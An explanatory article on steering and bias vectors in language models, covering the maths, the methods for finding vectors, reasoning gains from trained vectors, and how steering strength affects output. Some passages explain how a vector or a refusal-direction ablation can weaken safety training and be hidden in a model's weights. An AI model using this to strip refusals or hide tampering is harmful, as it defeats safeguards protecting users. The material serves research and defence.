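# Bias vectors in language models: steering behaviour, and the same mechanism as a means of attack

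## What is a bias vector in a language model?

A bias vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations, the same for every input. A well-chosen vector shifts the model's output in a particular direction without retraining. The tutorial *implementing activation steering* illustrates this with a vector that represents the difference between "love" and "hate". Adding the vector makes a model continue "I think dogs are" with "the absolute best", while subtracting it produces "icky, I hate them". Researchers use such vectors to study how models represent concepts and to adjust how models behave. Adding a vector can also weaken a model's safety training, so the technique is also a security concern.

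### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Each layer in a stack then computes further vectors from it. An activation is the vector computed for one token at one layer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the vector that passes between them has 3,584 numbers.

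The layers add to this vector; they do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each token separately. With x for a token's residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer computes

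x̃ = x + Attention(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

and after the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. Since everything is a sum, whatever enters the stream stays there until some later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A vector that someone adds halfway up the stack is therefore part of the input to every layer above. How much it matters there depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, because most models rescale the stream to a standard length before a layer uses it.

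### Three meanings of "bias"

In a neural network, a bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. A typical step inside a layer computes Wz + b, where z is the input, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is the bias, a learned list of numbers. The bias is like the intercept in the equation of a straight line.

A steering vector is a vector that someone chooses after a model's training and adds from outside while the model runs, to make a given behaviour more or less likely. The vocabulary of steering vectors has overlapped with that of bias terms from early on. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) wrote that they "bias the forward pass" (the computation from input to output) with a steering vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses "learned bias vector" for a fixed perturbation that its experiments apply to a model's activations.

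"Bias" can also mean social prejudice, a sense that is unrelated to constants but appears in the same papers. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had a model complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and", and varied the strength of an internal direction they labelled "gender bias awareness". The experiment used steering, which is bias in the technical sense, to act on social bias. The technical term implies no judgement, since a bias vector can make a model more prejudiced, less prejudiced or wordier. "Social bias" is the safer phrase when the subject is prejudice.

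### Why a steering vector is a bias term

Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and someone adds a steering vector v to the result, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength. Then

Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with bias b + αv. The two sides are exactly equal, so no one can tell them apart from their outputs alone. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare steering with other ways of changing a model. Steering changes only b. Fine-tuning a layer, which means training it further, changes both W and b. LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute) leaves b unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to W.

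A steering vector is more limited than a change to the weights. A weight change ΔW alters the layer's output by ΔW·z, which varies with the input, whereas a steering vector always alters it by αv. It therefore adds the same shift for a question about cooking as for one about chemistry, and any difference in its effect has to arise in later layers. A bias is also very small compared with a weight matrix. At a width of 3,584, it has 3,584 entries, while a square weight matrix has about 12.8 million.

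The identity also holds for the residual stream because the last step of an MLP is a matrix multiplication, to which a bias can be added. Adding αv to the stream after a layer gives the same result as adding αv to the output bias of that layer's MLP, and *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes its steering vectors this way. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) inserted a new bias vector at the end of the MLP in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and trained only these vectors, which contain 100,352 numbers in all.

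A vector added to a layer's input can also be folded into that layer's bias. Adding αv to the input z gives W(z + αv) + b = Wz + (b + αWv), so the new bias is b + αWv. The tutorial *implementing activation steering* derives this version and warns that it does not work for the residual stream, which is a sum and has no bias of its own. The method in the previous paragraph avoids this problem by using the bias of the MLP that feeds the stream. A vector added to one layer's input affects only that layer, whereas a vector in an MLP's output bias enters the stream and affects everything above it.

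The identity matters for security mainly because it means the steering change can be stored in the model's weights. Steering normally needs extra code that intervenes while the model runs, but an altered bias is part of the weights. The tutorial counts it as an advantage that no extra code runs afterwards and that one could in theory export the steered model. The absence of steering code therefore doesn't show that a downloaded model is unsteered.

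Where a bias is placed affects how it is trained. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector added directly to the residual stream with a bias placed deeper inside a block, whose effect passes through another function before reaching the stream. The training signal must pass back through that function to reach the bias, while the steering vector receives it directly and can move in any direction of the stream. Training "a single bias" in different places may well produce different vectors.

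### Where the equivalence breaks down

A bias term is added at every token of the prompt and the answer, on every run. It can therefore exactly reproduce the steering in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which adds a vector at one layer and at all token positions. Steering code can also add a vector at only some positions. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* (2025) add it only at the last token of the prompt, at one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. An ordinary bias term cannot do this, because Wz + b adds the same b at every position.

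The equivalence also fails when the steering depends on the input. For example, a developer might add a vector only when a detector flags the prompt. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), a paper about social bias, argues that adding the same vector to every input corrects some too much and others too little. Its method scales the vector by how far each activation already points along it, so the amount added varies between inputs and no single constant can replace it.

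A model's architecture can also prevent a bias from acting as a constant. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of technical reports on open models, records that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies normalisation (the rescaling step) after each sub-layer instead of before it. This step would rescale a bias inside the MLP along with the rest of the MLP's output, so the amount of the bias added to the residual stream would differ from token to token. To keep that amount constant, one has to add the vector after the normalisation.

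### Which models have a place for the vector

Many open models have dropped bias terms, but developers disagree on whether that is wise. The Qwen models lost them in stages. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the first version removed biases from most layers but kept them in the query, key and value projections, the three matrices that determine which tokens attention draws on and what it takes from them. *The novelty exposed* reports that Qwen2 also had these biases and that Qwen3 removed them. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) describes a research model based on the design of Meta's Llama but with biases in all linear layers, because a test at 1.3 billion parameters gave worse results without them.

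OpenAI's gpt-oss has biases nearly everywhere. The blog post *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch* lists them in the query, key and value projections, the attention output, the experts and the router. (Experts are parallel MLPs, and the router sends each token to 4 of the 32.) Hugging Face's *modeling_gpt_oss.py* includes a bias on the experts' last matrix, so a steering vector could be stored there without changing the architecture. However, what this bias adds to the residual stream varies with the experts chosen for each token. The attention output bias is simpler because it adds the same vector for every token.

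Query, key and value biases are also constants, but they have different effects. A query or key bias changes the attention weights and adds nothing directly to the stream. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) found the offset in Qwen2.5's keys so large that it crowded out the content. Its method subtracts the offset before compressing the stored keys and adds it back afterwards; the Llama models in its tests have no such bias and need no correction. Because the attention weights for a token sum to one, a value bias survives the averaging unchanged, and the output matrix then adds it to the stream as a fixed vector. Qwen2.5 therefore already has a kind of bias vector in its stream, limited to the directions that this matrix can produce.

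If a model has no suitable bias, one has to insert a new vector, and the program that runs the model has to support it. Vakada and colleagues inserted one at the MLP output. *BEFT* (2025) added biases to the attention of LLaMA-2-7B, which has none there, and found that a new value bias gave better results after training than a new query or key bias. Designing a model without bias terms therefore doesn't protect it against a bias vector, although the change has to add something to the model, whereas in gpt-oss it could replace the values of an existing bias.

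### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

Adding a bias vector v means replacing an activation x with x + αv, where α is the strength. Subtracting it uses a negative α. The size of the change depends on both α and the length of v, and papers treat length differently. *Steering Awareness* keeps each vector at the length computed from the data, while *implementing activation steering* mentions the option of first rescaling the vector to length one. A strength of 4 in one paper may therefore change the activation less than a strength of 2 in another.

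Projecting out removes whatever part of x lies along a given direction. Let r be a vector of length one. The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r, and the operation replaces x by x − (x·r)r. An example with two numbers per activation, r = (1, 0) and a strength of 2 shows how this differs from subtraction:

| Activation x | x + 2r | x − 2r | r projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
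| (−1, 4) | (1, 4) | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition and subtraction move both activations by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. Subtraction can also overshoot, as in the second row, where the activation already pointed away from r and ends up pointing away more strongly. Projecting out r moves the two activations by different amounts in opposite directions and leaves them identical, which removes whatever the model had encoded along r. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* performs this same operation when it sets its steering coefficient to −1.

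Projecting out r is not a bias, because the amount removed depends on x. It can still be built into a model permanently, as Arditi and colleagues prove. In matrix form the operation is (I − rrᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and rrᵀ picks out the component along r. Suppose a stream x has no component along r, and a layer adds Wz to it. Projecting r out of the sum x + Wz leaves x unchanged and turns Wz into (I − rrᵀ)Wz. A layer with the weights (I − rrᵀ)W gives the same result without any intervention.

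The proof holds only if the stream has no component along r before the layer adds its output, so the edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, from the embedding onwards, including any output biases. If it covers only one layer, the others can put the component back. Because the edit changes W, projecting out r is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a steering vector, even though r alone determines the change.

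### Terms from security research

A model refuses when it declines a request, usually one it was trained to treat as harmful. A jailbreak is any method of getting the model to comply with such a request. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that produce the response the attacker wants. In studies of backdoors, it is the share of prompts containing the trigger that do so. White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations, which anyone who has downloaded an open model can do.

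Attack success rates depend on how answers are judged. Arditi and colleagues scored answers in two ways, with a search for stock refusal phrases and with a second model that classified the content as safe or unsafe, and the two sometimes disagreed. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one altered model replied that it was happy to help and then explained that no such evidence exists. The phrase search does not count this as a refusal, although the answer contains nothing harmful. Another altered model opened with a refusal but then began to answer the harmful request.

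## How are bias vectors found, and how much behaviour can one carry?

To build a steering vector, a researcher must choose a layer, a direction and a length. Researchers usually choose the layer and length by trial and error, so the methods differ mainly in how they find the direction. The methods that need the least compute only run the model on contrasting texts and compare the activations. The one that needs the most trains the vector by reinforcement learning, the technique developers use to turn a language model into a reasoning model. This method gives the best measure of how much a constant shift can achieve.

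### Averaging over contrasting examples

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only one pair of prompts. To get the love-hate vector, they run the model on "love" and "hate", record the activations at one layer and subtract one set from the other. This largely cancels out whatever the two prompts share, such as being a short English word at the beginning of a text. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt.

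Everything else that distinguishes the two words stays in the vector. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs. A typical pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers, only one of which shows the trait. With n pairs, the mean-difference vector is

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

where h(xᵢ⁺) is the activation on the example with the trait in pair i, and h(xᵢ⁻) the activation on the example without it. Suppose each difference consists of the trait's direction plus something peculiar to that pair. If the peculiarities are unrelated, averaging shrinks them roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred pairs leave about a tenth of what one pair leaves. A difference that runs through all the pairs doesn't shrink. If the polite examples are also the longer ones, the vector will carry length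 along with politeness, and deliberately corrupted examples distort it in the same way.

The method needs labelled examples of both kinds and the ability to read activations, but no training. Producing the examples requires knowing the behaviour in advance, which is difficult when a developer suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour but has never seen it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. It first computes a list of strengths f = ReLU(Wx + c) from an activation x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs the activation as

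x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

apart from a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many non-zero strengths at once, so each activation ends up as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. A person or another model reads the texts on which a given strength is high and gives that direction a label. To steer with feature k, one adds a multiple of dₖ to the activations. The "gender bias awareness" direction in the experiment by Durmus and colleagues was a feature of this kind.

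Training the autoencoder takes a large collection of activations but no contrasting examples, and it produces a catalogue of features that can be used for many behaviours. Each label describes when a feature is active, which may not match what adding the feature does. The catalogue may also lack the direction one wants. Mack and Turner's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* points out that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its training data, so it is unlikely to learn features that matter only in unusual situations.

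### Optimising on a single example

One can also search for the vector directly. The starting point is one prompt and one continuation that the model would not normally write. The weights stay fixed, and the vector v is the only unknown. Gradient descent then looks for the v that minimises

L(v) = −log P(continuation | prompt, v)

usually with a limit on the length of v. In each round the model processes the prompt and the continuation with the current vector in place, the computation runs backwards to find how each entry of v affects the probability, and v moves a little in the direction that raises it. Reversing the sign gives a vector that makes a continuation less likely, and the two goals can be combined. Subramani and colleagues learned vectors from single prompts as early as 2022.

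Training a vector this way needs very little data, but it requires gradients and therefore white-box access. The vector may only make the target words more likely. Some vectors carry over to other prompts, but the results depend heavily on the example chosen, so it makes sense to train several vectors and test each on a few prompts not used in training.

### Searching without a target

Mack and Turner dropped the target continuation as well. Their method adds a vector at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximises

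Σₜ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖ᵖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

where hₜ(v) is the later activation for token t with the vector in place and hₜ(0) the same activation without it. A larger exponent p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and one can force each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones to get more variety.

A vector whose length R is very small changes nothing of interest, and one whose length is very large makes the model produce gibberish. For most of the prompts Mack and Turner tried, some length in between gave varied and fluent text. Random vectors of that length typically only reworded the normal answer. The later layers must therefore be unusually sensitive to the directions of the learned vectors, and Mack and Turner take this as a sign that the model uses those directions in its own computations.

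Their most striking result comes from Qwen-1.8B, a small base model (one not trained as a chat assistant). A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made the model work through problems step by step, and accuracy on other problems of the same type rose from 11% to 63%. However, a person has to read the outputs to learn what each vector does, and many vectors have little effect. In one run of 32 vectors on a prompt that Qwen-14B-Chat refuses, most only reworded the refusal. The method may reveal behaviours that nobody thought to look for, but it can't be relied on to find a particular one.

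### One trained vector per layer

Reinforcement learning can train a vector toward a goal without specifying the text the model should write. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added a vector at the end of every layer, started all of them at zero and froze every other weight. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer in a box and 0 otherwise. Each solution's score was its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If one of four solutions was correct, the average was 0.25, so the correct one scored 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then changed the vectors to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

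For Llama-3.1-8B this means training about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's parameters. One set of experiments used four models and two datasets: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with full tuning, which trains all the weights, and with LoRA, a low-rank adapter. A selection of the results, in per cent:

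| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Full tuning | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH | 1.5 | 40.8 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MATH | 0.8 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
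| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |

Across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors beat full tuning five times, tied once and fell behind ten times, by up to 6.9 points. Each test had 500 problems, so scores have a standard error of roughly two points and the smaller differences mean little. Four of the five wins came on the dataset not used for training. This fits Sinii and colleagues' explanation that a method with so few numbers to adjust is less able to learn the quirks of its training problems.

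Part of the rise from 0.6% to 73.8% probably comes from the vectors making the model use the required answer format, rather than solve more problems. Only a boxed answer counts, so an untrained model that solves a problem but writes the answer some other way scores zero.

In a larger experiment with seven models and six harder benchmarks, the vectors scored within about a percentage point of full tuning on six of the models. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, rose from an average of 26.1% to 42.3% with the vectors and 41.3% with full tuning. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors recovered about 70% of the gain from full tuning. Llama's low starting score of 3.9% can't fully explain this, because Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.3% and its vectors matched full tuning.

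### Why a low-rank adapter can do better

A LoRA adapter, unlike a fixed vector, can add something different at each token. In these experiments it changes the residual stream from h to h + BAz, where z is the input to the MLP's last matrix. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds (a·z)b, a steering vector b whose strength a·z is recalculated for every token. Sinii and colleagues used rank four, which gives four such vectors with separate strengths.

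Suppose the ideal change is to add 2b at half of the tokens and nothing at the rest. An adapter can do this if a·z is 2 at those tokens and 0 at the others. The constant vector with the smallest squared error is b, which is off by b at every token. In practice a constant does better than this suggests, because later layers can turn the same shift into different effects.

On GSM8K, the LoRA adapter raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 79.9% with the vectors to 85.4%, just short of full tuning. In the ten combinations where the vectors fell behind full tuning, the adapter caught up twice, narrowed the gap seven times and did slightly worse than the vectors once, although Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always bridges the remaining gap. In the 1.5B models, the adapter had about 27 times as many trainable parameters per layer as the vectors, so we can't tell from this comparison whether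 its dependence on the input or its extra capacity made the difference.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained models by reinforcement learning, then separately fitted one fixed vector per layer to make the original model imitate the trained one. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most of the tasks, which included mathematics, science and programming. A single vector worked well at low and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting its strength vary with the token improved the results at all four upper layers they tested, whereas a control with the same number of parameters and a constant strength brought no such improvement. A fixed vector probably works poorly near the output because few layers remain to turn a constant shift into different effects for different tokens.

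Fixed vectors did much worse, and sometimes failed altogether, when the teacher model they imitated had not been trained by reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar contrast in image generators: a LoRA adapter of the same size recovered more than the vectors after supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning. In that study, vectors fitted to copy a trained model missed part of its gain, but vectors trained directly on the reward exceeded it, so the shortfall came from the copying. For the same reason, Cai and colleagues' figure of 85% may understate what vectors can do, but this has not yet been shown for language models.

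### What the trained vectors do

When vectors are trained at every layer together, it is hard to tell which of them matter. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer of the same model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vectors averaged about 40% over six benchmarks, against 42.9% with vectors at all layers and 43.8% with full tuning. The untrained model scored 14.3% when its words were sampled according to their probabilities, and 24.8% when it always wrote the most likely word. Measuring from the higher of these two untrained scores instead of the lower reduces the apparent gain by more than a third.

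The vector at the last layer mainly raised the probability that the answer begins with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most likely word, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because a constant vector keeps acting after the first word, where it no longer helps.

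The vector one layer earlier did more, and its effect was harder to reduce to a single word. In the Qwen model, it made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as line breaks and the symbols that start a Python comment. Most of its effect passed through the last layer's MLP rather than through attention. Vectors in the middle layers gave the largest gains, but how they work is still unclear.

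Vectors also transferred between related models, though unevenly. Those from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the chat version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but those from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat version worse. When a transfer succeeds, the receiving model must already respond to the vector much as the original model does, since nobody trained the vector on it.

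### Training without correct answers

In a September 2026 study, Vakada and colleagues ran the procedure without using the correct answers. The model writes 32 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Solutions that reach that answer get a reward of +1 and the rest get −1, even when the answer is wrong. This works if the correct answer is the model's most probable one, because the chance that a different answer is the most common then falls exponentially as the number of solutions grows.

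With about 100,000 bias parameters, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.5%. The vectors were trained on those same 500 problems. On 4,500 other MATH problems, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.3% to 70.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 52.5% to 75.4%.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% with vectors trained using the correct answers, no better than with vectors trained without them. Full tuning improved from 77.0% without the correct answers to 87.9% with them. Training and testing used the same 500 problems, so full tuning may have memorised some of the answers, which a constant vector has much less capacity to do. Either way, full tuning scored 12 points higher than the vectors when both had the correct answers, so the two methods do not perform similarly under all conditions.

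The number of parameters explains little of the result. A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters did worse on all six of Vakada and colleagues' tests, with a smallest gap of 0.7 points. However, the adapter was applied only to the query projections in half of the layers, so it could change only the attention weights. Nine single-layer bias vectors of identical size differed widely in accuracy after training. Accuracy tended to be higher for vectors where small changes had a larger effect on the reward before training (a rank correlation of 0.92). A short test before training might therefore show which layers are worth using.

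A model can have more than one reasoning vector, and these vectors can have much the same effect without resembling each other. Vakada and colleagues compared their label-free vectors with others trained on 40,000 problems with known answers. The cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.22 to 0.33 in the earliest layers and close to zero in the last. Yet of the roughly 170 problems that the model newly solved with either set, it solved 129 with both. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth.

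### Does a vector only amplify what is already there?

Many researchers think steering vectors amplify abilities that a model already has. In 2025, Sinii and colleagues started from this assumption and then described their results as direct evidence for it. Their argument is nearly circular, because the high scores after training could also have come from new abilities that the vectors created. Better evidence has to come from what the model can do under other conditions before the vectors are trained.

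Voting provides some evidence that the vectors draw on ability the model already has. On MATH-500, Vakada and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B without the trained vectors scored 45.9% with a single attempt and 73.4% when they took its most common answer over repeated attempts. With the vectors, a single attempt scored 76.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from reaching in one attempt the answer the model already gave most often. Voting accounts for less than half of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 56.0% with a single attempt, 65.5% with voting and 79.5% with the vectors. Adding "To" to a prompt also improves scores, which supports the same conclusion because the word can't teach the model any mathematics.

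In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The numbers control a weight update, rather than a bias vector, made of fixed patterns derived from the model's own weights and from random matrices. A method for solving word problems doesn't fit into 26 bytes, so it must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

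The size of that gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text, but a table with results from another study puts it at 88.2%, which would reduce the improvement from 15 points to about three. On a wider set of six benchmarks, the same 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for similar results. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, in which case the ability would already be present in an especially strong sense. The argument also doesn't apply directly to bias vectors, because 100,352 numbers at 16 bits each take up about 200 kilobytes, enough to store a fair amount of new information.

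No mathematical rule limits a constant shift to amplification. For example, if an MLP unit computes max(0, w·x + b), with b = −10, and w·x never exceeds 5, the unit always outputs zero. If a steering vector in effect raises b to −3, the unit becomes active whenever w·x is above 3. The weights w were already in the model, but they had never affected its output. Whether this counts as amplifying an existing ability depends on whether "existing" refers to the weights or to the behaviour. A useful test would be to look for problems that a model solves with the vector but never without it, even in thousands of attempts.

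A vector can also strengthen a habit rather than an ability. Vakada and colleagues also applied their method to a model that answers questions about images. Of 1,000 questions, 49 asked for the age difference between two people in a photograph. Before training, the model mostly replied that it couldn't tell. After training, it answered "0" to all 49, which was correct once. On a test with audio recordings, two thirds of the improvement came from one type of question, which involved counting words with certain sounds, although the model's stated reasoning didn't support its answers. The majority vote used in training had rewarded consistency, and the vectors produced the resulting habit as readily as they had improved arithmetic.

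Amplification explains much, but probably not all, of the Qwen models' gain in mathematics. There is less evidence for Llama models and for other subjects. If the explanation holds more generally, a vector may be enough to bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed, as long as they remain in the weights.

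## How does adding or subtracting a vector change the output?

At its output, a language model converts the residual stream of the latest token into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A steering vector changes the output by changing these scores. If the residual stream has only two numbers and the model has a two-word vocabulary, one can calculate the whole effect by hand.

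### A model with two words

Suppose the stream is h = (1, 2) and the next word is either "Hello" or "Hi". Each word has its own row in the final matrix, and its score is the dot product of that row with h. Let the row for "Hello" be u_Hello = (1, 1) and the row for "Hi" be u_Hi = (2, 0). The scores are then 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two words, only the difference between the scores matters:

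P(Hello) = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 2)) = 0.73

Adding the steering vector v = (1, −1) gives (2, 1), with scores of 3 for "Hello" and 4 for "Hi", and P(Hello) drops to 0.27. Subtracting it gives (0, 3), with scores of 3 and 0, and P(Hello) rises to 0.95. The vector changes only the score of "Hi", but P(Hello) also changes because the two probabilities must add up to one.

For any strength α, the difference between the scores is

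(h + αv)·(u_Hello − u_Hi) = h·(u_Hello − u_Hi) + αv·(u_Hello − u_Hi)

The first term on the right is the difference without steering, and the second is the shift, which here equals −2α. The shift is the same for every prompt because the second term doesn't contain h, but its effect on the probability depends on the difference without steering. If "Hello" leads by 10 points instead of one, adding v still leaves it with a probability of 0.9997.

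A third word brings out something that two words can't show. Let "Hey" have the row (3, −2), so that its score starts at −1 and rises by 5 for each unit of strength, while the score of "Hi" rises by 2:

| Strength α | P(Hello) | P(Hi) | P(Hey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "Hi" rises and then falls. A word's probability grows only while its score rises faster than the average across all words, weighted by their probabilities. As the fastest-rising word becomes more probable, that average rate increases until every other word's score is rising more slowly than the average. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most words rise and fall this way in a simplified model, and reports the same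 pattern in real models. In the simplified model, words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there is a range of strengths at which the concept is already prominent but no single word dominates.

### Rescaling puts a ceiling on the effect

The calculation so far leaves out the rescaling that most models apply to the stream before the final matrix, usually to a root-mean-square of 1. For h = (1, 2) the root-mean-square is √((1 + 4)/2) = 1.58, and dividing by it lowers the starting difference between "Hello" and "Hi" from 1 to 0.63. A rescaled state with two numbers always has length √2. The vector u_Hello − u_Hi = (−1, 1) also has length √2, so their dot product always lies between −2 and 2.

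| Strength α | Difference, no rescaling | P(Hello) | Difference, rescaled | P(Hello) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.63 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.05 | −1.41 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −9 | 0.0001 | −1.90 | 0.13 |

Rescaling keeps P(Hello) from dropping below 0.12 at any strength, whereas without it, a large enough strength makes "Hello" as unlikely as one wants. Rescaling also limits how much the vector can change a real model's output, but that limit is far higher because a real model has thousands of numbers in its stream and much longer rows.

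Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the general version. Each layer also rescales its input, so what the layers add in response to the vector stays bounded while αv keeps growing. After the final rescaling, only the direction of v remains, and the scores approach those that v would produce by itself, whatever the prompt.

### Why too much strength produces incoherent text

The model starts to lose the prompt well before that limit. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the added vector is at right angles to it. If the added vector has length 10, the original content keeps 99.5% of its size after rescaling. At length 100 it keeps 71%, at 300 about 32%, and at 1,000 only 10%. The information about the question, the grammar of the sentence and the last few words all shrink together. The same few words then score highest at every position, so the model can't finish a sentence. In tests by Taimeskhanov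 and colleagues, the likeliest next words at a strength of 200 still suited the concept. They included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine.

Even small strengths make a model worse at predicting text, as measured by cross-entropy. Near zero strength, the increase in cross-entropy grows with α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. The formula has no linear term because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small step in either direction raises it. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of zero and then levelled off. The mathematics gains from trained vectors are consistent with this, because predicting ordinary web text and getting an answer right are different goals.

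*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with another model as judge. The target trait became more visible up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question kept falling as strength increased. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly saw the concept keep rising until it levelled off, though in some cases a full stop or a dash became the most likely word before the concept could appear. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may arise because a judge can't recognise a personality in incoherent text.

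Steering can damage answers by making them too long rather than nonsensical. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making a model more compassionate lengthened its answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above, while two other methods did not make them longer than normal.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest steering strength at which the output still depends on the prompt, then searching below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable loss of quality. They also show that the best strength varies with the prompt, so any single setting is a compromise. Steering for a harmless purpose may also weaken safety training.

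### What later layers do to the vector

The two-word model has nothing between the vector and the final matrix. In a real model, that is true only if the vector is added after the last layer. If it is added earlier, every later layer receives a changed input and adds a changed output, and these changes can affect the model's final output more than the vector itself does.

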